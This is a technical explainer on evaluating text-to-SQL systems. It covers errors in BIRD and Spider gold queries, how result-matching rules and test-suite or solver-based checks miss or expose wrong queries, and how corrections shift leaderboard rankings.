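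In practice, errors in gold queries both fail correct answers and pass wrong ones. Jin and colleagues found 12 items on which correcting only the gold query turned a fail into a pass for CHESS, a system based on GPT-4o. In five of them, the annotator had forgotten to remove duplicates when counting. On two of those five, a fine-tuned model called SFT CodeS-15B had passed because it made the same mistake.

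Models can learn such mistakes from faulty examples. In an ablation by Zhu and colleagues, a model trained on uncorrected BIRD items removed duplicates correctly in only five of the 30 problems that required it. In a smaller experiment reported by Kang, a model trained on 164 BIRD items, over half of them with wrong SQL, scored about 5% lower than when trained on corrected items. The size of that drop is uncertain because the test had 91 questions, so the difference is only a few answers. If a company gives its assistant faulty gold queries as examples, the assistant may copy the mistake, and if the test contains the same mistake, the test will count the wrong answer as correct.

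### What happened when researchers corrected 100 items

To measure the effect on a leaderboard, Jin and colleagues took a random 100 items from BIRD's development set and corrected 48 of them. They changed the SQL in 41 items, the question in 19 and the supplied knowledge in 17. They then ran all 16 open-source systems from the leaderboard that they could reproduce, on the original items and on the corrected ones. The systems mostly use models from 2024, so the scores are of historical interest, but the changes show what faulty gold queries can do:

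| System | Original score | Corrected score | Original rank | Corrected rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual-SQL | 73% | 71% | 1 | 7 |
| OpenSearch-SQL | 71% | 69% | 2 | 11 |
| GSR | 66% | 68% | 4 | 13 |
| GenaSQL | 64% | 81% | 6 | 1 (tie) |
| CHESS | 62% | 81% | 7 | 1 (tie) |
| MAC-SQL | 58% | 75% | 14 | 5 |
| SFT CodeS-15B | 56% | 52% | 15 | 16 |

After the corrections, twelve systems scored higher and four scored lower. On average, 16.4 answers per system were regraded from wrong to right and 8.0 from right to wrong, so the corrections changed the grades of about a quarter of all answers.

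A sample of 100 items is enough for some of these conclusions. The share of faulty items, 48%, has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 38% to 58%, which fits the larger audit. CHESS gained 26 answers and lost seven, and that improvement of 19 points, give or take about 11, is too large to be chance. SFT CodeS-15B's four-point loss could easily be chance.

The ranks are much less certain. On the original items, 11 of the 16 systems scored between 58% and 66%, so a few questions could move a system several places. GSR fell nine places although its score rose. Jin and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.32 between the original and corrected items, where 1 means the rankings are identical and about 0 means they are unrelated. With only 16 systems, the 95% interval runs from about −0.2 to 0.7, so the two rankings could be unrelated or fairly strongly related. Still, before correction, the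 same 100 items gave a ranking close to that of the full development set, with a correlation of 0.85, so it is unlikely that the small sample alone caused the reshuffling. The experiment supports the claim that annotation errors can change which system looks best, but a buyer can't use it to determine whether CHESS is better than Alpha-SQL, which scored 78%.

The corrections may also have favored some systems. Jin and colleagues revised each item in up to three rounds to reach agreement with SAR-Agent, which uses an OpenAI model. Nine of the ten systems that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o gained, compared with three of the other six. The corrected answers may lean towards the way OpenAI's models read a question, or some of the other systems may have learned the annotators' habits in training. CHESS also came first in a version where people had corrected only the SQL, so its lead doesn't depend on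 the reworded questions.

*MCI-SQL* (2026), from a separate group, found a similar effect on more items. Ten graduate students spent 15 days checking BIRD's development set and corrected 412 of its 1,534 items. On those 412, the group's own system scored 44.7% before the corrections and 65.8% after. Arctic-Text2SQL-R1, a model that learned partly from BIRD's uncorrected training items, rose only from 42.0% to 43.9%. On the whole set, the gap between the two systems grew from about three points to more than eight. The group had an interest in its own system doing well, but this is the pattern we would expect if the other model had learned the annotators' mistakes.

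Alrashed and colleagues at Google used automatic verification to audit Spider, BIRD and a third benchmark, KaggleDBQA, and found that over two-thirds of the SQL generator's apparent failures came from flawed benchmark labels. If a system appears to fail 200 of 1,000 questions but two-thirds of those failures come from faulty labels, it actually failed about 67, and its accuracy is about 93% instead of 80%, leaving aside any false passes. The share will tend to grow as systems improve, because they make fewer mistakes of their own while the faulty gold queries stay the same. When a good assistant fails a test question, there is therefore reason to check the gold query as well as the assistant.

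### Why audits of the same benchmark disagree

Estimates of BIRD's error rate range from 17% to 61%. The audits covered different parts of BIRD, but the main reason is probably that they used different methods and different definitions of an error:

| Audit | Items | Method | Share with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | About 2,500, training set | Experts check every item, others verify | 61.1% |
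| Jin and colleagues | 498, Mini-Dev | Model flags items, experts check them and look for similar faults | 52.8% |
| *MCI-SQL* | 1,534, development set | Students check every item in three stages | 26.9% |
| *Benchmarking Text-to-Python against Text-to-SQL* (2026) | 1,534, development set | Experts check only items without a consensus among three models | 16.9% |

*MCI-SQL* kept an original gold query if the corrected version returned the same result on BIRD's data, and it mostly left misleading hints alone. This is sensible for measuring scores on that data, but the faulty queries can return wrong results if the data change. Zhu and colleagues also counted errors in the question and the supplied knowledge.

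The lowest figure comes from an audit that accepted 1,193 items automatically because three language models agreed. Experts reviewed the remaining 341 and corrected 259 (76%). Starting with the questions where several models disagree with the gold query is therefore an efficient way to find errors. It misses errors that both the models and the annotator made, so a company should also check a random sample of the items where the models and the gold query agree.

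### What the benchmarks' authors have corrected

BIRD's team has corrected its development set at least twice. After a first cleaning in September 2023, GPT-4's score rose from 46.35% to 49.15%, according to BIRD's website. In November 2025, BIRD released a new version after five PhD researchers, helped by engineers and master's students, reviewed every item. Jin and colleagues' 52.8% figure is for the version before this release. The new version may still have some of the old problems. The example on its information page asks about the school with the highest free meal rate in a county, and the gold query ends in `LIMIT 1`, so it would hide any tie for first place.

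In July 2025, Spider 2.0's team first tried to make the questions clearer, rewording 71 of the 121 that had public gold queries. Jin and colleagues compared the two versions and found that the error rate had fallen only from 66.1% to 62.8%. The rewording had also added new errors to six items. One question asked for the percentage of motorcycle deaths among riders with and without helmets. In the new version, the assistant had to divide deaths by collisions, which can give a result above 100% if several people die in one collision.

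On 29 October 2025, the team updated the gold queries as well. The same day, XLANG Lab announced that it had fixed the evaluation software and refreshed the affected leaderboard scores. The audit used the gold queries from August, so its 62.8% figure doesn't apply to the current version.

A system that answered every question correctly couldn't reach the leaderboard's current best score of about 90% if most of the gold results were still wrong. The update may have fixed most of the faults that matter, or many of the faults may never have affected the results. The best systems may also have learned to reproduce the annotators' choices, since the answers are public. The score alone isn't enough to tell which of these explanations is right.

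## Comparing a generated query with the gold query

A grading program can compare either the text of the generated and gold queries or the result sets they return. Ideally it would establish whether the queries are equivalent, meaning they return the same result on any data the database could hold. Renggli and colleagues explain that no program can decide this for every pair of SQL queries, so every method in use is an approximation. When text comparison makes a mistake, it has usually failed a correct query, whereas most mistakes in result comparison are wrong queries that pass.

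### Comparing the text

In the small customer database, Ana, Ben and Cy placed four orders, all above $40. A gold query for "which regions had orders over $40?" could be:

```sql
SELECT DISTINCT region
FROM customers JOIN orders ON orders.customer = customers.customer
WHERE amount > 40;
```

An assistant could write this instead:

```sql
SELECT region
FROM customers
WHERE customer IN (SELECT customer FROM orders WHERE amount > 40)
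GROUP BY region;
```

Both queries list each qualifying region once, whatever the tables contain.

Exact string match, the simplest test, scores a query 1 if its text is identical to the gold query's and 0 otherwise. As *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026) notes, writing two filter conditions in the opposite order is enough to score 0. *OptiSQL* (2026) reduces this problem by standardizing capitalization, spacing and the order of conditions linked by AND before comparing the strings. The two queries above would still fail because they have different structures.

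Clause-by-clause set match, an older metric from the Spider benchmark, splits each query into its clauses (`SELECT`, `WHERE`, `GROUP BY` and so on) and compares the items in each clause as a set, so their order no longer matters. The assistant's query would still fail because it has a `GROUP BY` clause that the gold query lacks.

*ETM* (Ascoli, Kandikonda and Choi, 2024) shows that Spider's set-match script also passes some wrong queries. The script ignores join conditions, so a query that joins dogs to breeds by breed code matches one that compares the code with the breed's name. It also ignores the number after `LIMIT`, and any `DISTINCT` outside a function such as `COUNT`. On BIRD, the script can't parse many queries and counts them as wrong. Five systems with execution accuracies of 37–52% on BIRD scored only 6–9% on set match.

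Ascoli and colleagues propose Enhanced Tree Matching (ETM) as a replacement. ETM parses each query into a tree of its operations, rewrites both trees into a standard form and checks whether they match. Some rewriting rules always apply, such as removing the temporary names a query gives to tables. Others depend on the schema. For example, `COUNT(*)` and `COUNT(customer)` are interchangeable only if the schema forbids NULL in the customer column, and `SELECT DISTINCT name` and `SELECT name` only if the schema requires every name to be unique.

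ETM should still fail the assistant's query above, because none of its 26 equivalence rules covers replacing `DISTINCT` with `GROUP BY`. One of the rules can also pass a wrong query. To find customers who have never ordered, a query can use a left join and keep the customers without a matching order, or use `NOT IN` with the list of customers from the orders table. ETM treats these as equivalent whatever the data. But if even one order has no recorded customer, the list contains a NULL and the `NOT IN` query returns nobody, because the missing customer could be Dee.

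When the rules are sound, a text match is better evidence than matching results, because it shows that the two queries agree on all data. Comparing text also doesn't require a database. A grading program can therefore accept the queries whose text matches and run the others, since a text mismatch alone is little evidence that a query is wrong.

### Comparing the results

Written as a formula, execution accuracy is:

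EX = (1/N) × Σ 1[R(pᵢ, Dᵢ) = R(gᵢ, Dᵢ)]

Here N is the number of questions, pᵢ is the generated query for question i, gᵢ is its gold query and Dᵢ is the test database. R(q, D) is the result set that query q returns on database D. The expression 1[…] equals 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. A program computes this in four steps:

1. Run both queries on the same database instance, with a time limit.
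2. Normalize the two result sets, for example by sorting the rows and rounding the numbers.
3. Give the question 1 if the result sets match, and 0 if they differ or the generated query failed.
4. Average over all questions.

If the generated query and the gold query return different results, they aren't equivalent, except in cases such as ties, where more than one result is valid. They may not be equivalent even if the results match, because the match could be a coincidence on that one database.

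BIRD's paper, *Can LLM Already Serve as A Database Interface?* (2023), requires the two results to be "identical". Whoever writes the comparison program must still make several decisions about what counts as identical, and these decisions vary between benchmarks.

### What counts as the same result

Suppose the assistant forgets `DISTINCT` in the question about regions. Its query returns North three times and South once, while the gold query returns each region once. BIRD's program turns both results into sets, which keep one copy of each row, so the answer passes. Spider's current program compares multisets, which keep the number of copies, so the same answer fails. *Enabling Privacy-Preserving Natural Language Access to Industrial Smart Meter Data* describes a looser rule that accepts extra columns if the number of rows is right. The three rules grade four possible answers as follows:

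| Generated result | As sets | Counting duplicates | Extra columns allowed, same number of rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| South, North | pass | pass | pass |
| North, North, North, South | pass | fail | fail |
| North 3, South 1 (with the number of orders) | fail | fail | pass |
| North | fail | fail | fail |

In *ModularSQL*, Zhou and Lin (2026) measured how much the treatment of duplicates affects the score. They ran a system based on the model Qwen3-Coder on 1,532 BIRD questions. It scored 72.1% when they compared results as sets, ignoring duplicates, and 65.9% when duplicates counted, a difference of 95 answers. For three published collections of answers from the same kind of system, the gap was 5.8 to 6.8 percentage points.

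Some of those 95 answers may be correct. Renggli and colleagues found 151 gold queries with `DISTINCT` in Spider's test set, but only a small fraction of the questions specifically asked for unique values. Zhou and Lin also tried adding `DISTINCT` automatically whenever at least 80% of the rows in a result were repeats. This made 30 failing answers match the gold result but caused eight matching answers to fail, so the gold query sometimes returns mostly repeated rows.

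Row order should matter only if the question asks for an order. *UniQL* compares rows in sequence when the gold query contains `ORDER BY`, and ignores the sequence otherwise. Comparing in sequence can fail a correct answer when there is a tie. Ana's two orders total $150, the same as Ben's one order, so a ranking of customers by spending can start with either of them. The gold query might return Ana first and the assistant's query Ben first. The test's author can prevent this mismatch by specifying in the question how to break ties.

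Columns cause more disputes, because questions rarely specify them fully. *SQLMorph* (Malekpour, Riahi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question that asks for schools' names and their "full street address". The gold query returns the name and the street. The system MAC-SQL also returned the city and ZIP code and failed the comparison, although its answer fits the question at least as well. An extra column is also easier to fix than a wrong number of rows. *Both Ends Count! Just How Good are LLM Agents at "Text-to-Big SQL"?* (2026) points out that a user can drop an unwanted column from the result, but has to write and run a new query to correct the rows.

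According to *SIRIUS-SQL* (2026), column order matters on BIRD but not on Spider. Renggli and colleagues say that BIRD ignores column order, but the code that Zhou and Lin quote compares whole rows, which makes the order matter. Comparison rules are often poorly documented, so a team that reuses a benchmark's program should read its code.

Programs that ignore column order usually compare only the values, not the column names. Suppose someone asks for the number of orders and customers in each region, and the North has three orders and two customers. If the assistant calculates both numbers correctly but swaps the headings, it reports two orders and three customers, and a program that compares only values marks the answer correct.

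Comparing numbers requires some tolerance, because two correct calculations can differ in the last decimal place. Rounding to a fixed number of decimals can hide large relative differences between small values. *DSABench* (2026) rounds to two decimals for one of its groups of databases, so return rates of 0.012 and 0.008 would count as equal, although the first is 50% higher. Rounding also doesn't help when the units differ, for example when one query returns 0.83 and the other 83%.

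The program has to treat two NULLs in the same position as equal, even though SQL's = operator doesn't. It also needs a rule for whether NULL matches 0. If a region has no refunds, a query that adds them up normally returns NULL, or 0 if it replaces missing totals with zero. Most users would read 0 as "no refunds" but might read NULL as missing data, so the test's author should choose which result to accept.

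A plain comparison of results counts two queries as equal when both return no rows, even if one misspells a region and the other uses the wrong year. In Spider's test set, 25 gold queries return no rows, and Renggli and colleagues found that 21 of them are wrong. A team should check every gold query that returns no rows before using its question.

The time limit can affect the score, because a slow but correct query can pass on one machine and fail on another. *ReToolSQL* (2026) allows 30 seconds per query and runs eight at a time, while Zhou and Lin allow five seconds and leave out two questions whose gold queries take longer. Users won't wait indefinitely, so it makes sense to count time-outs as failures but report them separately from wrong results.

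### The rules in two products

Databricks publishes the rules that Genie's standard test mode uses:

| Genie's query or result | Rating |
|---|---|
| SQL identical to the gold query | Good |
| Same result set | Good |
| Same data in a different sort order | Good |
| Numbers that round to the same four significant digits | Good |
| Extra columns | Bad |
| A single value that differs from the gold value | Bad |
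| Empty result or an error | Bad |
| No gold query, or a result that the program can't match or assess | Manual review |

If Genie includes the number of orders for each region in its answer to the question about regions, it gets a Bad, though many users would welcome the extra information. Since sort order doesn't matter, a ranking that starts with the smallest customer can get a Good. An empty result counts as Bad even when the right answer is "none". Editors can change a rating by hand, but it is easier to write questions that name the expected columns and have at least one row in the answer.

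The tolerance for numbers is wider than it may seem. $1,234,567 and $1,235,400 match despite being $833 apart, because both round to $1,235,000. Counts of 10,001 and 10,004 customers also match. But $1,235,400 and $1,235,600 don't match, although they are only $200 apart, because the second rounds to $1,236,000. A team that compares results with its own program can avoid this inconsistency by setting a maximum relative difference, such as 0.01%, instead of rounding. A difference below 0.1% is harmless on most dashboards, but an accountant reconciling two ledgers would need to see it.

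Genie compares at most 5,000 rows of each result. If a larger result is in a different order from the gold result, Genie may compare different rows and rate a correct answer Bad. Databricks recommends using gold queries that return fewer rows, or the same `ORDER BY` in both queries. Even when large results are in the same order, an error after row 5,000 could go unnoticed.

The published rules don't cover duplicate rows. To find out how Genie treats them, a team can take a question that Genie answers correctly, temporarily enter a gold query that returns some rows twice, and check the rating.

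An open-source toolkit from IBM lets a team apply several rules to the same answers. Hassanzadeh, Perlitz and colleagues (2026), in *Text-to-SQL Evaluation Toolkit*, describe four ways of comparing results:

- **Execution accuracy** requires an exact match and takes the order into account if the query specifies one.
- **Non-empty execution accuracy** counts a match only if both results contain rows.
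- **Subset non-empty execution accuracy** also allows extra or missing columns.
- **BIRD execution accuracy** compares sets, so that scores are comparable with BIRD's leaderboard.

Queries that return an error or time out count as wrong. The toolkit can also compare the text of the queries in several ways, from matching exact strings to comparing parsed and optimized queries, and it accepts more than one gold query per question.

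Applying several matching rules helps explain a score. If an assistant gets 70% with non-empty matching and 82% with subset matching, then 12% of its answers differ from the gold result only in their columns, and a person can review those. *Enabling Privacy-Preserving Natural Language Access to Industrial Smart Meter Data* (2026) uses the same idea to separate errors in column order from harmless extra information. IBM's toolkit can also put the gold query's `SELECT` clause into the generated query and rerun it, which tests the joins and filters regardless of which columns the assistant chose.

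The subset score is too lenient to serve as the main result. It allows missing columns, so an answer to "how many customers ordered in each region?" could pass even if it listed the regions without the counts.

Malekpour and colleagues give partial credit for individual cells. Precision is the share of returned cells that are correct, and recall is the share of the gold result's cells that the query returned. MAC-SQL's answer about the schools had a precision of 50%, because half its columns were extra, and a recall of 100%. In tests with deliberately damaged queries, returning too many rows lowered precision by 76 points and left recall unchanged, while returning too few mainly lowered recall. These scores are useful for debugging but less useful for deciding whether users can rely on an answer, since a customer list with 95% of the right cells is still wrong.

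### How often each comparison is wrong

Ascoli and colleagues measured false passes and false fails for nine systems on Spider, BIRD or both. The systems use models from 2024 or earlier, including GPT-4, so the rates describe older assistants. The ranges run from the best system to the worst, as a share of all questions:

| Comparison | False passes, Spider | False passes, BIRD | False fails, Spider | False fails, BIRD |
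|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execution accuracy | 10.0–23.0% | 11.1–17.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Clause-by-clause set match | 2.8–6.1% | 1.1–1.7% | 3.2–17.5% | 20.7–28.9% |
| ETM | 0.0–0.1% | 0.0–0.3% | 0.0% | 0.8–2.7% |

The DAIL-SQL system had an execution accuracy of 50.1% on BIRD, but 17.4 percentage points of that, about a third of its passes, were false passes.

These figures depend on a strict definition of a false pass. A generated query counts as wrong if it could return a different result from the gold query on any data the schema allows. For example, if the schema allows NULLs in the `customer` column, writing `COUNT(customer)` where the gold query has `COUNT(*)` is a false pass even if every order in the company's database has a customer. Some false passes would therefore never give a user a wrong number, though others would as soon as the data changed.

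The 0.0% for false fails is also less impressive than it looks, because the study takes the gold query as the standard. When an assistant's query disagrees with a faulty gold query, the study doesn't count the fail as false, even if the assistant's query is right. When Jin and Zhu's team corrected the faulty items in a sample from BIRD, many such fails turned into passes.

ETM's rates are probably too favorable, because Ascoli and colleagues wrote its rules after examining false fails from the same systems and benchmarks they used to test it. A newer assistant that writes SQL differently would likely need rules that ETM doesn't have yet.

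*Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) provides more recent evidence of how many good answers an exact comparison marks wrong. On BIRD, 54.2% of the answers in the study had the same result set as the gold query. GPT-5.4 then graded the answers, allowing for differences of form and for faulty gold queries. It accepted 1,105 of the 1,515 answers it could settle, or 73%. The differences of form were typically a name in place of an ID, or both values when the question asked only which was larger. The exact comparison therefore seems to have wrongly failed nearly one answer in five, but this is a rough estimate because GPT-5.4 also makes mistakes and the human check covered only ten answers.

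### Choosing a rule for a number, a list or an export

For a single number on a dashboard, the program can ignore the column's name and compare the values. Money and averages need a small relative tolerance, while counts should agree exactly. The question should specify the unit, so that 0.83 and 83% aren't both reasonable answers.

For a list that someone will read, such as the regions with orders over $40, it is reasonable to compare the results as sets. Row order usually doesn't matter, an extra column does little harm, and the reader can still see which regions are in the list if rows repeat. But two customers can have the same name, and a set would merge them, so a list of people should include a customer number. If the question asks for a ranking, the order has to match except within ties.

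An export needs the strictest rule because a spreadsheet or another program will process the rows without anyone reading them. If a faulty join repeats Ana's $100 order, comparing the results as sets misses the duplicate, and the spreadsheet total is $100 too high. The comparison should therefore count duplicates, cover every row, require columns and their names to match exactly, and keep values at full precision.

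A single comparison rule for the whole test will be wrong for some questions, and Renggli and colleagues suggest deciding which relaxations to allow for each question. The simplest way is to record the rule next to the gold query when writing it. Someone who chooses the rule after seeing the assistant's answers will be tempted to pick one that lets those answers pass.

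## Testing on more than one database

A generated query may return the same result set as the gold query only because of what the test data happen to contain. Running both queries on extra databases built so that common mistakes change the result exposes many of these coincidences, but not all. When the results differ, someone still has to find out which query is wrong.

### How a wrong query can match

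In the small customer database, only Ana's second order, for $50, separates the query that counts distinct customers from the one that counts rows:

| Test data | Distinct customers | Rows |
|---|---|---|
| Without Ana's $50 order | North 2, South 1 | North 2, South 1 |
| With Ana's $50 order | North 2, South 1 | North 3, South 1 |

Without that order, every customer has exactly one order, so the number of orders equals the number of customers. More data doesn't necessarily help, because a million customers with one order each would hide the mistake just as well.

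*SpotIt+* (Tremante, Klopfenstein and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from BIRD, a question about districts where the average income "exceeds $8000 but is no more than $9000". The generated query correctly uses `> 8000`, while the gold query uses `BETWEEN 8000 AND 9000`, which includes 8,000. The lowest income in the database is 8,110, so the two queries return the same result and the mistake in the gold query goes unnoticed.

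### What a program can prove

No program can decide equivalence for every pair of queries, but a program can often prove that two queries aren't equivalent by finding one counterexample database, on which they return different results.

Proving that two queries agree on all possible data is harder. Some tools can do it for a limited part of SQL, but one of them, SQL-Solver, can't produce counterexamples for pairs that differ, according to *Bound to be Complete* (2026). Other tools prove agreement only for tables up to a certain size. If a search finds no counterexample, one may still exist outside the range it covered. *Verifying Text-to-SQL Queries under Changing Business Semantics* (2026) warns that a limited number of tests can't give an unlimited guarantee, even if they use a solver.

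Execution accuracy on one database is an upper limit on how often an assistant's queries are equivalent to the gold queries. If a test requires the results to match on every database, adding a database can lower the score but not raise it.

### Test-suite accuracy

Zhong, Yu and Klein (2020), in *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites*, developed a way to choose the extra databases automatically. It has four steps:

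1. Make near variants of the gold query, each with one change. The program might replace a column or a comparison, raise or lower a number by one, change a text value, or delete part of the query. Zhong and colleagues made 94 variants per query on average.
2. Generate 1,000 random databases for each schema. The values are partly random and partly taken from the gold query's own constants and numbers or text close to them. The program fills the tables in an order that keeps the links between them valid.
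3. Go through the databases and keep one only if it separates the gold query from a variant that none of the databases kept so far has separated.
4. Count a generated query as correct only if it matches the gold query on every database kept.

A gold query might list the regions with orders over $40, and its variants might use `amount >= 40`, `amount > 39`, `amount > 41` or no filter. If a random database has a West region with a single order of exactly $40, it distinguishes three of the variants from the gold query, because they list the West and the gold query doesn't. To distinguish `amount > 41`, the program needs another database, such as one with a region whose only order is for $41. A $40 order in the North wouldn't distinguish any of the variants, because larger orders already put the North on the list.

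Zhong and colleagues used the method on 21 systems that developers had submitted to the Spider leaderboard. On average, 6.5% of all answers matched on Spider's own databases but failed on the extra ones, and the worst system's rate was 9.0%. On the most complex questions, the average was 11.0% and the maximum 17.6%. The overall ranking of the systems hardly changed. These systems date from 2020 or earlier, so the rates are out of date, but harder questions are still likely to produce more false passes.

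The 6.5% is lower than the 10.0–23.0% that Ascoli and colleagues later found on Spider with other systems. One likely reason is that Zhong and colleagues replaced the constants in each generated query with those from the gold query, to match Spider's official scoring, which ignored constants. A query that filtered for the wrong year could therefore still pass. A company that uses the method should skip this step.

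As a check, Zhong and colleagues examined 100 generated queries that passed on all the extra databases but failed Spider's comparison of clauses. All 100 were equivalent to the gold query, which is good evidence that few wrong queries passed, at least among those from older systems. They recommend checking again later, because developers will start to optimize for the new measure.

The method takes a lot of computing to set up. Building the databases for Spider took about a week on 16 processors, and the program kept 42 databases per question on average. Running the gold queries on all of them took 75 minutes, compared with 1.2 minutes on the original databases.

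Random data can also fail to expose a wrong query. A database can separate "younger than the average dog" from "no older than the average dog" only if it contains a dog of exactly average age, which random values rarely produce. If a gold query has many filters, it will probably return nothing on a random database, and then most wrong queries return nothing too. To avoid this, *Searching for Better Database Queries in the Outputs of Semantic Parsers* (2022) first searches for a database on which the gold query returns something, then checks whether that database separates the variants.

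### Searching for a counterexample with a solver

A program can calculate what a database would have to contain for two queries to return different results, instead of generating databases in the hope of finding one. *VeriEQL* (2024) describes a tool that does this for tables of limited size, an approach known as bounded equivalence checking. In *SpotIt* (2025), Klopfenstein, He and colleagues extended the tool to handle more of the text and date functions common in generated queries, and used it to re-grade answers on BIRD.

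SpotIt takes two queries and a maximum number of rows per table, K. It represents every value in the tables by a variable and translates the task into one logical formula:

Φ = (the data obey the schema's rules) ∧ (R₁ is the first query's result) ∧ (R₂ is the second query's result) ∧ (R₁ ≠ R₂)

The symbol ∧ means "and". A solver, a standard program for such formulas, then either finds values that make the whole formula true, which form a counterexample database, or shows that none exist. In the second case, the queries agree on all databases with at most K rows per table.

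Klopfenstein and colleagues illustrate this with two queries on a table R:

```sql
SELECT id FROM R WHERE id > 1;
SELECT id FROM R WHERE id > 2;
```

With K = 1, the table has at most one row. If that row's id is 1 or less, both queries return nothing, and if it is 3 or more, both return the id. The results differ only if id > 1 is true and id > 2 is false. The only whole number that fits is 2, so the counterexample is a table with one row whose id is 2.

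SpotIt looks for a counterexample with one row per table, then raises the limit step by step to five. With one row per table, counting rows and counting distinct customers always give the same answer, because nobody can have two orders. With two rows, one customer can have two orders, so the row count is 2 and the distinct customer count is 1. Because the search starts with so few rows, the counterexample is very small, and a person can easily see why the queries differ.

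Finally, SpotIt runs both queries on the counterexample in a real database, because the formula doesn't reproduce every detail of SQL. For example, when all the values in a column are NULL, the solver and the database SQLite can sort the rows differently, so the solver may report a difference that doesn't exist.

The limit on rows can hide errors in queries that involve count thresholds. Suppose the gold query lists customers with more than 10 orders and the generated query lists those with more than 20. With at most five rows in the orders table, both queries always return nothing, so the search finds no difference. On BIRD, raising the limit above three rows produced few additional counterexamples, but a company whose questions often involve such thresholds can't rely on that result.

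Klopfenstein and colleagues applied SpotIt to ten systems on 1,533 BIRD questions, checking only the answers that had passed BIRD's own test. They report in the introduction that accuracy fell by 11.3% to 14.2%, but their results table shows drops of 9.8 to 13.5 percentage points. When they also tried each counterexample on the other systems' answers to the same question, the drop was 10.2 to 14.3 points. Between 15% and 21% of the answers that had passed now failed.

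SpotIt could translate 93.6–97.1% of the query pairs into a formula. For example, it doesn't support ranking functions such as `RANK`. It found counterexamples in less than four seconds on average, with a time limit of 600 seconds. Pairs that were unsupported or ran out of time counted as passes, so some differences probably remain undetected. SpotIt also compares results as sets, as BIRD does.

### Counterexamples that real data rule out

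A solver can use any data the schema allows, including data the company would never have. For a question about a football team's average "build up play speed", one query used `AVG`, which skips missing values, and the other divided the sum by the total number of rows. SpotIt showed that the queries can give different results by using a row with a NULL speed. The actual database has no missing speeds, so both queries would have given a user the same answer.

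Tremante and colleagues reduced this problem by using a program to find rules that hold in the existing data. It records, for example, which columns have no NULLs, which have only a few possible values, and the range of each numeric column. Some of these rules hold only by chance in the sample. After a language model, GPT-5.1, reviewed them, 1,916 of the 6,264 rules remained. The solver's counterexamples then had to satisfy those rules.

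The review matters because a rule that is too strict can hide a real mistake. In the question about incomes above $8,000, the program had recorded a range of 8,110 to 12,541. With that range as a rule, the solver couldn't use 8,000, the only value for which the two queries give different results. The language model relaxed the range, and the solver found the difference.

With the reviewed rules, the ten systems lost 6.1 to 8.8 points, compared with 8.7 to 12.5 points in the same study without them. The ranking changed less too. The table shows the four systems that scored highest on BIRD's own test, with each system's rank among the ten in brackets:

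| System | BIRD's own test | SpotIt, sharing counterexamples | SpotIt+ with reviewed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSC-SQL (32B) | 71.3% (1) | 57.8% (4) | 63.4% (2) |
| GenaSQL-2 | 70.5% (2) | 59.1% (1) | 63.6% (1) |
| Alpha-SQL | 69.4% (3) | 55.0% (6) | 60.6% (5) |
| GenaSQL-1 | 69.2% (4) | 59.0% (2) | 63.2% (3) |

In the last column, GenaSQL-2 leads CSC-SQL by two questions out of 1,533, so the experiments are weak evidence about which of the leading systems is best. They are good evidence that testing on a single database overstates how well each of the ten systems reproduces the gold queries.

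### Building data from the query's steps

*ParSEval* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2025) also uses a solver, but to build test databases rather than to compare the two queries directly. It breaks a query into steps, such as filters, joins and grouping, and creates small databases whose data exercises each step. It then runs both queries on these databases, so it doesn't need a complete logical translation of both.

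To test a query for "players under 25 with a rating above 8", ParSEval needs data that includes a player under 25 and an older one, a rating above 8 and a lower one, and a player under 25 without a matching high rating. Rows that fail a condition are as important as rows that meet it. When Chen and colleagues generated only rows that met the conditions, about 10% of the results were false passes, partly because such data can't distinguish a left join from an ordinary join.

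One example is a question about which players have the highest rating. The gold query returns every player for whom no higher rating exists, while the generated query sorts the ratings and keeps the first with `LIMIT 1`. The two agree unless there is a tie for first place. In a small database from Chen and colleagues, Abby and Burnie both have a rating of 8.2, so the gold query returns both players and the generated query returns only Abby. The method of Zhong and colleagues did not distinguish the two queries because this mistake is not a small change to the gold query.

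To compare the methods, Chen and colleagues examined 1,534 pairs of gold and generated queries from BIRD by hand and found that 979 were not equivalent. They then measured how many of the 979 each tool detected within 360 seconds per pair:

| Tool | Non-equivalent pairs detected |
|---|---|
| ParSEval | 91.0% |
| Test suites as in Zhong and colleagues | 76.3% |
| VeriEQL | 46.2% |
| SQLSolver | 27.9% |

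The comparison favors tools that support many SQL features, since an unsupported pair counts as undetected. It used VeriEQL without SpotIt's extensions, and ParSEval's own developers ran it. Many of the 979 pairs probably also differ on BIRD's own data, so the 91.0% isn't the share of false passes that ParSEval would catch.

ParSEval missed nine pairs because it didn't vary the number of NULLs. In 2026, Chen, Miao and colleagues presented an interactive version of ParSEval, using an example of a mistake that also involves NULLs. One query counts schools with `COUNT(School)`, and the other uses `COUNT(CDSCode)`, where `CDSCode` is the school's identification code. In a generated table of three schools, one with a NULL name, the first query returns 2 and the second returns 3. Users can upload their own schema and queries, choose which rules the data must obey, and decide whether duplicate rows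 matter.

### Building data from the question

The methods so far start from SQL, usually the gold query. In *SynSQL*, Habibollah and Rafiei (2026) instead have a language model write the test data from only the question and the schema. The model first selects the tables and columns that could be relevant, then fills them with rows. A second prompt, the critic, rates the data for variety, valid links between tables and relevance to the question, among other things. If the average rating is below 8 out of 10, the model tries again, up to three times. The gold query is used only at the end, when a generated query must match its results on both the original database and the new one.

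On BIRD, five systems lost 6.3 to 9.1 percentage points of accuracy when GPT-4.1-mini generated the data. On the older Spider benchmark, four systems lost 3.1 to 5.7 points. GPT-5.4, the most recent model in the study, matched the correct answer on 54 of 135 Spider 2.0 questions (40.0%) with the original databases. When data from Gemini 3 Flash was added, 19 of those 54 answers no longer matched, a drop of 14.1 points. The sample is small, but the result suggests that matching by coincidence isn't limited to older models.

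Habibollah and Rafiei also tested a simpler method on BIRD, asking GPT-4.1-mini for test data in one prompt, without the selection of columns or the critic. It revealed less than half as many differences as the full method for each of the five systems.

Even the full method often produces data that don't work with the gold query. On BIRD, the gold query returned at least one row for only 82% of the questions. Habibollah and Rafiei looked at 84 failures in a sample of 500. In 40 of them, the model had left out a table or column that the gold query uses. In the other 44, the values didn't match the query. For example, the model wrote "owner" where the real database has "OWNER", or "Prague 1" where the gold query has "Prague". An ambiguous or inconsistent item in BIRD caused 17 of these 44 failures.

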